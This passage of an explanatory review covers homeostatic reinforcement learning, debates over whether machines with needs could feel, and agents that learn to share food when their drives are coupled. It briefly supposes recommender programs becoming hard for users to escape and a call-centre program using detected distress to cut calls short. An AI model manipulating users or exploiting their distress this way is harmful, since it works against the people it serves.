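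These results show that the network adapted well, but not that vulnerability was the cause. All the networks started with a learning rate of 0.005, and the one with a constant rate had to keep it even when the labels were changing so fast that a higher rate would probably have helped. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically. They also did not include a network that simply tried a slightly higher or lower rate every 100 images and kept whichever worked better, with no digits to accept or reject. If that network had done equally well, the benefit would have come from testing different rates, not from vulnerability.

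The published pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, also departs from the idea. Man and colleagues write that a network that misreads a digit can mispredict the digit's effect on itself, which makes errors dangerous. But in the pseudocode, the learning rate moves in the direction the network predicted, whatever the digit was. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8 and accepts it, its learning rate goes up, as it would after an 8. The mistake therefore can't harm the network the way mistaking a toxic mushroom for an edible one can harm a person.

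Man and colleagues suggest that their method could improve recommendation programs by helping them follow people's changing moods and tastes. They add that such programs might become so good at this that users would struggle to escape them. A network with needs of its own could therefore be useful to a company but bad for its customers.

### Learning to walk in order to eat

Naoto Yoshida, a researcher at Kyoto University, has spent several years testing how much behaviour an agent can learn from homeostatic rewards. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared several ways of turning internal states into rewards for agents that had to control their own movements. Rewarding the fall in drive from one step to the next worked best. In a 2024 study of "integrated behaviour", Yoshida and other colleagues found that simulated agents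 learned whole-body movement as a by-product of regulating their internal states, because they had to move to get the food they needed.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) give a simulated animal a need for two nutrients, "red" and "blue". The animal has four legs and eight joints, and it chooses a force for each joint at every step, 20 times a second. It senses its posture and movements, the distance to nearby food, and its level of each nutrient. In the basic version, each level falls by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball of the matching colour raises it by 0.1. The animal dies if either level goes below −1 or above 1. Without food, an animal that started at the set point would last about five and a half minutes of simulated time. To stay in balance, it has to eat a ball of each colour roughly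 every 33 seconds.

The researchers wanted to know whether such an agent would compromise between nutrients as real animals do. Suppose an animal needs 100 units each of protein and carbohydrate, but its only food contains twice as much protein as carbohydrate. Biologists have described three patterns:

- An animal may stop where its total intake is as close as possible to the target, at 120 units of protein and 60 of carbohydrate.
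- It may eat until the excess of one nutrient equals the shortage of the other, at about 133 and 67.
- It may regulate only one nutrient and ignore the other. If it regulates carbohydrate, it ends up with 200 and 100.

Yoshida and colleagues (2024) reproduced all three patterns by changing the animal's metabolism while keeping the same reward formula. For the second, they let a surplus of one nutrient make up for a shortage of the other. They could also shift the compromise by giving one nutrient more weight in the drive. They suggest designers could use this method to predict how a household robot would balance demands such as charging, cooling and housework.

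The two patterns are not very surprising. The drive in this study is the squared distance from the set point, so an agent that minimizes it will tend towards the first pattern, and the researchers built the substitution behind the second into the animal's body. It is more impressive that the agent achieved these balances by controlling eight joints. Homeostasis was not quite its only motive, because the researchers also gave it small penalties for bad posture and effort to make training easier. In their description of the simulation, hunger doesn't weaken the animal's legs. The animal can die, but it walks as well just before death as when full, so it has needs without being vulnerable in the narrow sense.

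*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that such agents can keep acquiring new behaviours even when they learn only from bodily information and motivation. Yoshida also worked with two other researchers to apply homeostatic rewards to a real robot. Robots suit such experiments because many already have sensors for battery level, motor temperature and wear. In the AlphaGalileo press release *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, Lee Sungwoo, the lead author of a proposed framework, describes internal states as "a context for judgment". An overheating motor would then change how a robot learns and decides instead of only triggering a fixed response such as switching the motor off. Lee's group plans to study how bodily damage would affect an agent's attention and planning.

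### How far this is from language models

The agents described here are tiny compared with the large language models behind today's most capable AI systems. The digit classifier in *Need is All You Need* has about 68,000 adjustable weights, whereas large language models have billions. Yoshida and colleagues' 2025 review lists versions of homeostatic reinforcement learning that work with camera images, continuous movement and a physical robot, but none that use a language model.

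The main obstacle to giving a large language model needs is probably how it is trained and used, rather than its size. Developers first train the model to predict text, and then usually reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Neither kind of training depends on the condition of the computer that runs the model. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay the same however well or badly it answers. The method in *Need is All You Need* regulates the learning rate, so it would have nothing to regulate in a model that has stopped learning.

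The easiest way to give a language model a homeostatic variable would be to tell it in its instructions that its energy is at 30 per cent and will fall by another 5 points with every wrong answer. Like the chatbot's "health", this energy level would be only a label, because the model would have the same weights and computing power available at 5 per cent as at 100. It might still write as if it were tired, since it has learned from a great deal of text by tired people, and it might even answer more carefully.

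A more serious attempt would regulate something the model needs in order to work. Suppose a software agent built on a language model has a budget of computing time, which it replenishes by completing tasks correctly. As the budget shrinks, the agent has less time to reason about each task, so it makes more mistakes and regains less time. That would be a real feedback loop, even if the operator could top up the budget in a second. But the agent would also have to learn to adjust its behavior to its budget. A model that had learned only to predict text might report the shortage accurately and still waste computing time.

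## Can a machine with needs feel anything?

Engineers can build a robot vacuum cleaner that turns back early when its battery is low without knowing whether a low battery feels like anything to it. The usual way to describe such feeling comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Presumably there is something it is like to be a hungry dog but not a thermostat. Nobody can observe this directly from the outside, so anyone who claims that a machine feels needs a theory of what produces feeling and reasons to think the machine has what the theory requires.

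Solms and colleagues hold that affect is the most basic form of consciousness, older in evolution than conscious sight or thought and necessary for both. In PRISM's *Engineering Consciousness*, Solms draws part of his evidence from the brainstem, which controls breathing and wakefulness. Children born with almost no cerebral cortex but a working brainstem still seem to show pleasure and distress. He accepts that a sceptic could call these reactions reflexes, so he also cites patients who had electrodes in the brainstem for medical reasons and in whom stimulation produced feelings. This is evidence about where feelings arise in people, but it doesn't show whether software that does a similar job would feel anything. For that, Solms and colleagues rely on the design of their simple software agent.

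### How the agent works

The agent uses active inference, a method that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain. Unlike Keramati and Gutkin's agents, an active inference agent has no separate reward. It has a model that assigns probabilities to its sensor readings, and its designers write the set points into the model as predictions. If the agent has to stay warm, the model gives warm readings a high probability. When the thermometer reads 5 °C, the agent can reduce the mismatch by changing its estimate of what caused the reading (perhaps the thermometer is faulty) or by moving to a heater, which makes the prediction come true.

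The theory measures how improbable a reading is by its surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. An agent usually can't calculate surprise exactly, but it can calculate a related quantity, free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. If it keeps free energy low, surprise stays low too. To choose between plans, the agent also has to look ahead, and for this it uses expected free energy:

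expected free energy = expected surprise − expected gain in information

Suppose an agent's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. Being fed then has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and being hungry has 3.32 bits. The agent can visit one tree today.

| Plan | Chance of fruit | Expected surprise | Information gained | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar tree that has fruit on half of all days, at random | 0.5 | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |
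| A new tree that either always or never has fruit | 0.5 | 1.74 | 1 | 0.74 |
| A familiar tree that has fruit nine days in ten | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

The agent picks the plan with the lowest number. It likes the reliable tree best. The new tree and the unreliable one offer the same chance of a meal, but the agent prefers the new one because a visit would show what kind of tree it is.

Solms and colleagues' agent has no direct access to its world. One program tracks the true state of its surroundings, and another tracks the true state of its simulated body. At each step, the agent receives only a limited set of sensor readings from these programs and sends back only an action. Solms and colleagues call the boundary between the agent and these programs a Markov blanket, a statistical term for a layer through which all influence between a system and its surroundings must pass. The agent's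 body is also outside this boundary, so the agent has to estimate how hungry it is and can get this wrong.

The agent's three needs compete in a changing world, and it prioritizes one at a time based on how large each need is, what it is likely to need later and what is available nearby. If the needs were for food, water and rest, an agent that was hungrier than it was thirsty might still go for water when it was next to a pool and far from food. The agent follows a plan for its main need and leaves the others to routine. Meanwhile, it compares what happens with what it predicted, becomes more or less confident in the plan, and keeps checking whether another need should take over.

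Confidence here depends on how the agent spreads its probabilities. An agent that gives one plan a 95 per cent chance of being the best is confident, while one that gives four plans equal chances is not. Solms and colleagues propose that the physical basis of the agent's affect is its changing confidence that it will survive. Things go well for the agent when this confidence rises and badly when it falls.

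They also write that such agents "feel their own uncertainty", but according to a technical note in the paper, the present version of the agent does not observe its uncertainty. The uncertainty is a property of the agent's estimates, and its main effect is to make the agent look for information. A reader who thinks feeling requires some awareness of one's own state would want to see a version that does observe its uncertainty.

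### From regulation to feeling

Solms and colleagues explain the purpose of feeling using the example of animals caught in a burning building. Automatic breathing fails them in the smoke, and they have no inherited reflex for finding better air. If they ran at random, a few would escape by chance and the rest would die. An animal that feels itself suffocating can notice that the feeling eases near the floor and gets worse by the stairs, and change course while it is still alive. On this account, feeling lets an individual learn within minutes a response that would otherwise take generations to evolve by natural selection.

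They then describe three features of feeling. It has valence, meaning it is good or bad for someone. A lack of oxygen, for example, is bad for the animal in the building but not for the universe. Feeling also has a quality, so overheating and suffocating feel bad in different ways. And it is selectively salient, because an animal can't attend to every need at once, so it feels the one that currently requires a decision.

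The second feature rests on an argument that an organism's needs can't be combined into a single total. Suppose an animal's overheating and suffocation are both at 8 out of 10. If these were amounts of the same thing, its total need would be 16 out of 20. It could reduce that total by moving away from the flames, but it would still suffocate if it did nothing about oxygen. Solms and colleagues conclude that an organism has to treat its needs as separate categories, as weight and height are separate, and they suggest that this may be where the felt qualities of experience come from.

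Solms and colleagues are right that a lethal shortage can be missed if needs are simply added together. An animal at 10 for suffocation and 0 for heat is about to die, yet its total is lower than that of an animal at 6 for both. But separate categories don't have to be felt. A car has separate gauges for fuel and oil pressure, and no amount of fuel makes up for a lack of oil, yet hardly anyone thinks that low fuel feels different to the car from low oil. Solms and colleagues also accept that their agent must ultimately compare its plans on a single scale, expected free energy. The agent keeps the needs separate in its model but combines their consequences when it chooses a plan.

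They would answer that the car lacks the other features, and that feeling requires all three. In their view, a feeling is simply a state that is good or bad for its owner, differs in kind from the owner's other states and stands out when it matters. This view depends largely on what it means for a state to be good or bad "for" its owner. Drought is bad for an oak, but this doesn't show that the oak has a point of view. Solms and colleagues admit that they use "subjective" in a limited sense at this stage. They rely on the Markov blanket to supply the rest, arguing that because the agent can only estimate its needs, there is a difference between how things are and how they are for the agent. A critic can accept this difference and still ask why an estimate should be accompanied by experience.

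The philosopher David Chalmers made that objection famous as the "hard problem". He argued that explaining a mental function, such as telling red from green, never automatically explains why the function comes with experience. Solms and colleagues reply that he was thinking of functions such as vision. They argue that someone whose experiences of red and green had always been swapped would still stop at traffic lights, whereas someone whose pleasure and pain were swapped would seek out burns, avoid food and die early. This is a good contrast, but Solms and colleagues concede in a note that it shows only what an affect must feel like if it is conscious. It doesn't rule out an agent that avoids damage and feels nothing.

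### A test borrowed from zebrafish

At a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, the experts present, including Solms, voted informally on which single test gives the best evidence that a non-human agent is conscious. They chose the hedonic place preference test.

In the ordinary version of the test, an animal learns to prefer a place where it has had something it needs. Faunalytics' *Use of Conditioned Place Preference/Avoidance Tests to Assess Affective States in Fish* describes fish that spent more time where they had received food, avoided an area where someone had chased them, and remembered both after the food and the chasing had stopped. Solms and colleagues think such behaviour can be explained without consciousness, since evolution has prepared animals to follow food. The hedonic version therefore uses substances such as cocaine or morphine, which feel good to people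 but provide no nourishment. Zebrafish return to the place where they received these drugs. Evolution did not prepare them to look for cocaine, so the natural explanation is that they like how it feels.

The researchers would test their agent similarly by reproducing sensor readings that previously accompanied food in a place without food. For example, if food has always come with a blue light, they would put a blue light over an empty corner. The agent should estimate that it can reduce its hunger there, give hunger priority and go to the corner. It should keep going back until its energy is so low that the other readings outweigh the light. Solms and colleagues predict this behaviour and discuss how to interpret it, but report no experiment in which the agent did it.

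Solms and colleagues also anticipate the objection that the test would show only that someone can hijack a reward, since the designers gave the agent a signal to follow and then faked it. An email program that lets through a cleverly written advertisement makes a similar mistake, and nobody thinks it feels pleasure. They reply that drugs hijack a reward signal in people too, and that human feelings must also have some mechanism, which evolution "programmed". Having a programmed mechanism therefore can't rule out feeling, or people would have no feelings.

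This reply refutes the claim that a hijacked signal can't involve feeling, but it gives no positive reason to think that it does, as Solms and colleagues acknowledge. They imagine an unfeeling agent with a faulty sensor that registers the drug as nutritious. This agent would pass the test, although it would soon run out of fuel. They conclude that passing proves nothing by itself and that we have to look at the mechanism. They think gently pushing their own agent away from its preferred state would be just as informative, because the agent would also have to estimate its condition under uncertainty.

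But the unfeeling agent is closer to theirs than this suggests. If we gave it a second gauge that measured its real energy once an hour, it too would return to the corner for a while and leave before it starved. It would still lack any estimate of how sure it was. Weather programs produce such estimates about rain, so the argument has to be that uncertainty about one's own needs is special. People who accept this will believe their agent feels before any test begins, and watching it head for the blue light won't persuade anyone else. Solms and colleagues want their peers to agree on a method in advance so that critics can't change the criteria later, but the peers would first have to agree on the mechanism, which is what is in dispute.

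Solms and colleagues trace feeling to the brain's poor access to the body. About 10 million sensory neurons have to supply a 1.5-kilogram brain with information about some 30 trillion cells. They say that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own state would have no place for subjectivity. Robots can often measure their own state very accurately. If the theory is right, a designer could make a robot feel less, without changing its needs, by giving it better sensors.

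### Why Seth thinks life matters

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, starts from much of the same theory but reaches a very different conclusion. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He also advises Conscium, a company that helps fund Solms's project.

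Seth mainly argues against the assumption that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. A computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't get wet. Simulating something is certain to produce it only if it is itself a computation, and Seth thinks we have no good reason to assume that consciousness is one.

In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's brain cells one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input just as the cells did. The person's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to believe that their experience fades away during the process, so silicon seems able to support experience. Seth replies that such parts may be impossible to make. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by drifting freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an enormous number of points. Some neurons may also fire partly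 to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which would help keep them alive. If no silicon part could do all this, we can learn little about real brains or machines from the thought experiment.

Seth argues that living things regulate themselves at every level. A person regulates their temperature, and each of their cells is also maintaining itself. Biologists call a system autopoietic if it continually produces its own parts and its own boundary. A cell does this, but a car factory doesn't, because it produces cars rather than its own parts. In a computer, the program can continue unchanged while someone replaces the memory chips. In *Anil Seth Finds Consciousness in Life’s Push Against Entropy*, Seth told Quanta Magazine that a conscious system might have to be one that "cares about its persistence all the way down into its mechanisms", though he said he could not demonstrate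 this.

Seth and Solms come closest to agreeing about robots. Seth accepts that a physical robot could need energy and an intact body, and that it would then have real, though non-biological, homeostasis. Solms and colleagues quote this passage and add that, by Seth's own criteria, such robots would be "artificially alive" and conscious. Seth doesn't go that far in the accepted manuscript of his article, where he grants the homeostasis but says in the same sentence that autopoiesis would be missing. Solms and colleagues answer that Friston has shown how to engineer autopoiesis as well. But Friston's demonstration was a computer simulation, so Seth could object, as he does with a simulated rainstorm, that simulating a process doesn't produce it.

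Seth is open to the possibility that a machine could be conscious if it were in some relevant sense alive, even if it weren't made of carbon, and he says that his case may be "wrong altogether". His critics question what being alive adds. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes the approach but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, an engineer could aim for those properties directly. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and expresses doubt that anyone can draw a convincing limit around the materials that could support consciousness. Seth observes that every known conscious system is alive, but they all also evolved on Earth and contain carbon, and he doesn't treat those facts as requirements.

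In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains that biological naturalists often leave unclear which property computers lack and why it matters. One version of the view is that computers can't do something sophisticated that consciousness requires. This version becomes less plausible each time a computer does the thing in question. Another possible version is that a computer would lack consciousness whatever it did. No behaviour could refute this version, but nothing we observe machines failing to do could support it either.

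Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees with Seth that biology matters but rejects the theory of prediction that Seth shares with Solms. A male funnel-web spider can live for years in his den, catching whatever walks past. Staying there is the best way to avoid surprises, but he has to leave to find a mate and produce offspring. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea without ever finding out whether the timing was right. Godfrey-Smith concludes that action is for getting things done, whether or not it makes an animal's sensations more predictable.

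A designer of active inference agents could write "has mated" into the spider's preferences, and the spider would then leave the den. That works as engineering, but the preference would explain the behavior, and describing it in terms of prediction would add little. The example is harder to reconcile with Solms and colleagues' account, which ties affect to an agent's confidence that it will survive. The spider's chances of survival fall as soon as he steps outside, so if he feels anything that draws him out, it must come from something other than that confidence.

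### The same controller in a simulation and in a robot

A thought experiment shows what divides these views. A program manages three needs of a walking robot: battery charge, motor temperature and the condition of one knee. After it has controlled a simulated robot for a year, engineers copy it, unchanged, to a computer inside a real robot with the same design. Both versions then receive identical readings: the charge is at 8 per cent, the knee is failing and the charger is 30 metres away. They carry out the same calculations and choose the same limping route.

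If the real robot's battery runs out, the program stops mid-step, and someone has to carry the robot back and buy a new knee. When the simulated battery runs out, a number reaches zero and the run ends, but the computer works as well as before. The engineers can restart the program and, with every setting unchanged, repeat the run exactly.

On Solms and colleagues' account, none of this should affect what the program feels, because it receives information only through its Markov blanket, and the readings are the same as the robot's. If the robot is in distress at 8 per cent, so is the simulation, every time someone reruns it. Solms and colleagues accept something like this for their own agent, which repeats itself exactly whenever they start it in the same way. Yet they write that a wrong estimate moves the agent "toward its own oblivion", unlike a language model. In the simulation, oblivion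 is the end of a run, and a conversation with a language model also ends. The difference is that the agent's calculations are about avoiding its end, which is no more real than the end of the conversation.

Seth would deny that the simulated robot feels anything, for the same reason that the simulated storm is dry. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* offers a simulated calculator as a counterexample, because it really does add. If feeling is a kind of estimating, as Solms believes, then simulated feeling is feeling, just as simulated addition is addition. But if feeling is more like digestion, it needs the right materials. Seth points out that the objection that the simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it assumes what it was meant to establish, that simulated people can feel.

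The real robot is a harder case for Seth because its needs are real, but it still falls short of his standard. Its processor performs each calculation the same way at 8 per cent charge as at 100 per cent, and nothing in the processor works to keep it in existence, whereas a starving neuron's own survival is at risk. Another argument that Seth finds interesting also counts against the robot. Some researchers distinguish ordinary software, which can move from one computer to another, from "mortal" computation, which depends so closely on its particular hardware that it ends when the hardware does. Seth suggests that brains, if they compute at all, probably compute in the second way. To compare a simulation with a robot, engineers would copy the same program from one to the other, and a program that can be copied like this is by definition ordinary software.

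Damasio, who traces consciousness to feelings about the state of the body, is more open to the possibility that the robot feels something. He would presumably distinguish it from the simulation, which has only a description of a body. But he expects any machine consciousness to differ from ours, and a robot whose owner can replace its knee and recharge its battery lacks the mortality he considers important. He hasn't said what the difference from human consciousness would be like, or how anyone could detect it.

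A more thorough sceptic holds that regulation is never enough for feeling, whether it takes place in a simulation, a robot or a cell. On this view, both versions of the program steer away from damage, but neither feels anything. Chalmers's argument, which is often taken to support this view, supports only the weaker claim that a function does not explain experience. Experience could still always accompany the function. Chalmers himself used the silicon-neuron thought experiment to argue that a silicon brain could be conscious.

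The sceptic can make a more definite argument from integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of cause-and-effect structure in the physical parts of a system, regardless of what the system is for. Under the theory, two machines could regulate the same needs equally well, yet one would be conscious and the other not because their circuits were connected differently. If the computer that ran the simulation and the one inside the robot had the same circuits, the theory would imply much the same about both, and the failing knee would be irrelevant. The theory is highly controversial. A sceptic who rejects it still has to explain why regulation comes with feeling in dogs, since presumably no one has identified an extra ingredient in them.

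Moving from a simulation to a real robot matters a great deal to people, whichever theory is right. The owner can lose an expensive machine, and a robot limping towards its charger can knock over a child. Whether the move matters to the program is less certain. If the engineers leave the program in a data centre and let it steer the robot by radio, the robot could fall down the stairs and break beyond repair while the program carried on as before and could be given another body. The damage to the robot would be real, but the program would still receive it only as a set of readings that differed from its predictions.

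## Can linking two agents' needs make one help the other?

Yoshida and Man gave simulated agents needs and let them learn whether to feed a hungry partner. The agents learned this behavior reliably only when part of the partner's drive counted towards their own, an arrangement called homeostatic coupling. Yoshida and Man presented a first version at a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. Their longer paper of June 2025, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, uses the same three worlds and adds agents that must work out a partner's state from its outward expression.

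### Three small worlds

The simplest world copies an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one had any. In Yoshida and Man's version, one agent, the possessor, always has food. At each step it can eat or pass food to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. A High agent that gets no food has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low at each step, and a Low agent stays Low until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, so a partner that starts High and never gets food lasts about 20 steps on average.

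The second world is a row of five squares with food at the right end and the partner stuck at the left. To feed the partner, the possessor has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a number that falls by 0.003 per step, as in the earlier worked example, so each agent needs a meal about every 33 steps. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. A delivery and the walk back take ten steps, and the possessor's own meal takes two, so it can feed both agents in less than half its time.

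In the third world, an open field, both agents can move around, fetch food, eat it and pass it on. Their energy falls by 0.001 per step. While both can move, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that cuts its energy to −0.7 and leaves it unable to move. The other agent then has about 300 steps to bring food before the injured one reaches −1 and the episode ends. A meal restores 0.3 energy in the December 2024 paper but 0.1 in the 2025 paper, so a rescued agent in the later version has about 100 steps to find another meal before it gets stuck again, instead of about 300.

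Only the open field involves vulnerability in the narrow sense, because it is the only world where low energy stops an agent from feeding itself. In the other two, a starving possessor can eat, walk and pass food as well as a full one. Experiments in those two worlds therefore test whether an agent with needs will share, but not whether vulnerability makes it more willing to.

### The coupling formula

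Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- **None:** the agent has its own needs and can't see its partner's energy.
- **Cognitive:** it can see its partner's energy, but its reward depends only on its own.
- **Affective:** it can't see its partner's energy, but its partner's drive counts towards its own.
- **Full:** it can see its partner's energy, and its partner's drive counts too.

In the affective and full conditions, the agent's drive is

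D = D(self) + w × D(partner)

with the weight w set at 0.5, so the partner's drive counts half as much as the agent's own. As before, the agent earns reward when D falls.

In the food-sharing world, Yoshida and Man give each state a probability that reflects how desirable it is, 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. The drive is the negative logarithm of that probability, or 0.05 for High and 3.00 for Low. Moving an agent from Low to High lowers its drive by about 2.94, and protecting a High agent from a 10 per cent risk of dropping to Low is worth 0.29 on average. With w at 0.5, the possessor counts these amounts at half when they apply to its partner. The table shows what each action is worth to the possessor over a single step, compared with neither agent getting food.

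| Possessor | Partner | Value of eating | Value of passing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.29 | 1.47 | Pass |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 1.47 | Eat |
| High | High | 0.29 | 0.15 | Eat |
| Low | High | 2.94 | 0.15 | Eat |

When only the partner is Low, passing is better if w is above 0.1. When both are Low and w is at most 1, the possessor eats first and can feed its partner on the next step. At w = 0, passing has no value in any row.

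An agent that plans further ahead has even more reason to share. A partner that has just eaten stays High for ten steps on average, while a possessor that drops to Low after giving food away can eat on the next step.

In the five-square world, the choice depends on how hungry each agent is. A meal is worth 9 to an agent at −0.5, so giving it to a partner at −0.5 is worth 4.5 to the possessor. A possessor at −0.3 would get 5 from eating the meal and would keep it. At −0.2 it would get only 3, so it would do better to give the meal away, ignoring the energy it uses on the walk.

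### What the agents learned

Yoshida and Man trained agents 20 times in each condition and measured how long both agents stayed alive. In the food-sharing world, they stopped each episode at 2,000 steps. Possessors in the "none" and cognitive conditions rarely passed food, and the episodes stayed short. In the affective and full conditions, possessors learned to share and the episodes became long.

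The affective possessors passed food very often, without knowing whether their partners were hungry. This is a reasonable strategy for an agent that can't see its partner's energy. By a one-step calculation, a High possessor gains by passing once the chance that its partner is Low exceeds about 11 per cent, and that chance is 19 per cent after two steps without food. Possessors in the full condition could see when their partners were Low, and fed them more often at those moments.

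The results were similar in the other two worlds. Agents without coupling did not learn to help, whether or not they could see their partner's energy. In the five-square world, affective possessors fed their partners at many different energy levels, so the partners' condition varied widely. In one example from the open field, a coupled agent collected food and carried it to an injured partner, which got the partner moving again.

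### Reading a partner through oneself

In the 2024 experiments, the simulation gave the agents their partner's exact energy level, as an observation, as part of their drive, or as both. Animals, however, have to judge one another's hunger or pain from faces, sounds and posture. In the 2025 paper, Yoshida and Man gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that the other agent could see. A small neural network, the encoder, produced the expression from the agent's energy level. Yoshida and Man set the encoder's weights at random and kept them fixed. Both agents used the same encoder, much as members of one species tend to grimace in similar ways.

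The possessor observes its own energy and expression, and uses these pairs to train a second network, the self-decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the self-decoder to its partner's expression. If the partner's expression matches the one the possessor shows when its own energy is −0.4, the self-decoder will estimate the partner's energy at about −0.4. The possessor squares this estimate to get the partner's drive and adds half of that drive to its own.

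Yoshida and Man also ran the experiment with an untrained self-decoder, whose weights were still random. For the cognitive and full conditions, they tested one version in which the agent observed its partner's raw expression and another in which it observed the decoded estimate. The table gives the average number of steps the pair survived in the five-square world, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The affective agents don't observe their partner's state in either form, so they have only one result for each kind of decoder.

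| Decoder | What the agent observes | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Trained | Decoded estimate | 342 ± 36 | – | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained | Raw expression | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Untrained | Decoded estimate | 295 ± 26 | – | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at the set point and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps. The cognitive agents' results are all close to this number, so these agents probably fed their partners little or nothing. With coupling and a trained decoder, the pairs survived at least six times as long. The full condition averaged higher than the affective one, but the intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether also observing the partner helped in this experiment.

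With the untrained decoder, the possessor was adding a more or less meaningless number to its drive, yet pairs with coupling still survived more than three times as long as pairs without it. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and have not explained it. They did not see it in the food-sharing world, and they suggest it may have to do with energy being a continuous number in the five-square world.

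One possible explanation is that a random decoder's output still changes with the partner's expression, and so with its energy. If the output happens to move away from zero as the partner starves, the possessor earns reward for feeding it, just as it would with a trained decoder, but if the output moves towards zero, the possessor earns reward for letting the partner starve. Across 20 random decoders, this would produce a mixture of long and short episodes, which fits the wide intervals in the bottom two rows. Results for the individual runs would help show whether this explanation is right. If it is, some of the agents that helped had badly wrong estimates of their partner's energy, and a badly trained decoder could also make a coupled agent harmful.

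Yoshida and Man conclude that agents can learn empathy, but their agents learned only to read a partner's state and act on it. Yoshida and Man themselves set w, the weight each agent gives its partner's state, at 0.5. The self-decoder also works only because both agents have the same encoder, and a robot and a human would not share one.

### Was the result built in?

The obvious objection to this study is that Yoshida and Man wrote the partner's welfare into the agent's goal and then found that the agent promoted it. They say openly in their 2024 paper that they add a "hypothetical homeostatic coupling term" to the reward function. If they had made w, the weight on that term, negative, the same agents would have gained from their partner's hunger, and we would not say that linking their needs had made them cruel.

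The failure of the cognitive agents in the food-sharing world was also predictable. Yoshida and Man show from the rules of that world that a possessor with only its own needs always does best by eating, whatever its partner's energy is, so seeing that energy gives it no reason to share. Similarly, a call-centre program rewarded only for short calls would not become kinder if it learned to recognize distress in a caller's voice, and it might use the information to end difficult calls sooner.

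A selfish possessor has little incentive to keep its partner alive, even though the episode ends for both when the partner starves. The agents get no reward for surviving, and a possessor that is already full has almost no reward left to gain by continuing.

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) discusses this objection and argues that coupling is more than a bonus for helping. Sanyal built a small agent that does not learn. It predicts how each plan would affect its own internal state and picks the plan that scores best for itself. Before comparing plans, it adds the partner's distress, multiplied by a weight, to its own. In a one-step test, an agent holding food, with its energy at 0.55 and its partner's at 0.20, switched from eating the food to passing it at a weight of about 0.91. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the link between the two agents' distress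 or fed a false reading of the partner's energy into that link, even though it still chose plans the same way.

This shows that the helping depended on the coupling, but an agent with a welfare bonus would also stop helping if someone removed the bonus. Sanyal's scoring formula subtracts points for "body-budget error", which the program calculates as the agent's own distress plus the weighted distress of its partner. The partner's distress therefore lowers the score directly, as it would with a welfare bonus, and the two designs differ mainly in where the programmer puts the term.

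A coupled agent has a reason to help, but it may lack the time or energy to do so. In Sanyal's second test, the agent had to carry food along a corridor with a hazard in the middle. When living and moving used little energy, a weight of 0.25 was enough for the agent to deliver the food. When they used more, the agent never helped within the time available, even at a weight of 1.

Yoshida and Man's study is still informative because they specified the drive their agents had to reduce, but not the behaviour that would reduce it. In the five-square world, nothing rewards the possessor for picking up food or walking towards its partner. It had to learn that it could reduce its drive by taking its partner food that it could have eaten on the spot. The self-decoder experiment also shows that a coupled agent can help using an estimate of its partner's state rather than the true value, at least when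 both agents express their states in the same way.

The result for uncoupled agents in the open field was harder to predict. Either agent might have an accident and need rescuing, so a selfish agent could gain from having a partner that was alive and willing to help. Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) suggested that agents might protect others for such reasons. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents did not learn to do so. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because neither agent had a selfish reason to make the first rescue when its partner had never rescued anyone.

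In that world, the same neural network also controlled both agents, so a coupled agent always had a partner coupled to it just as strongly. Yoshida and Man did not test what happens when only one of two active agents is coupled to the other.

### Sharing without needs

Other researchers had already made agents help one another by adding a partner's reward to the agent's own, without giving either agent any needs. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used the formula

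utility = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

Yoshida and Man's formula has the same form, apart from overall scale, but uses drives instead of rewards. Their weight of 0.5 corresponds to an α of one third.

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and gathering mushrooms. Suppose each gets 2 if both hunt, a gatherer always gets 1, and a lone hunter is gored and gets −2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that its partner will too. An agent with an α of 0.5 also has a reason not to leave its partner hunting alone, so it should hunt if it is at least 37.5 per cent sure. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that making even one of the two agents prosocial made it more likely that both would learn to hunt.

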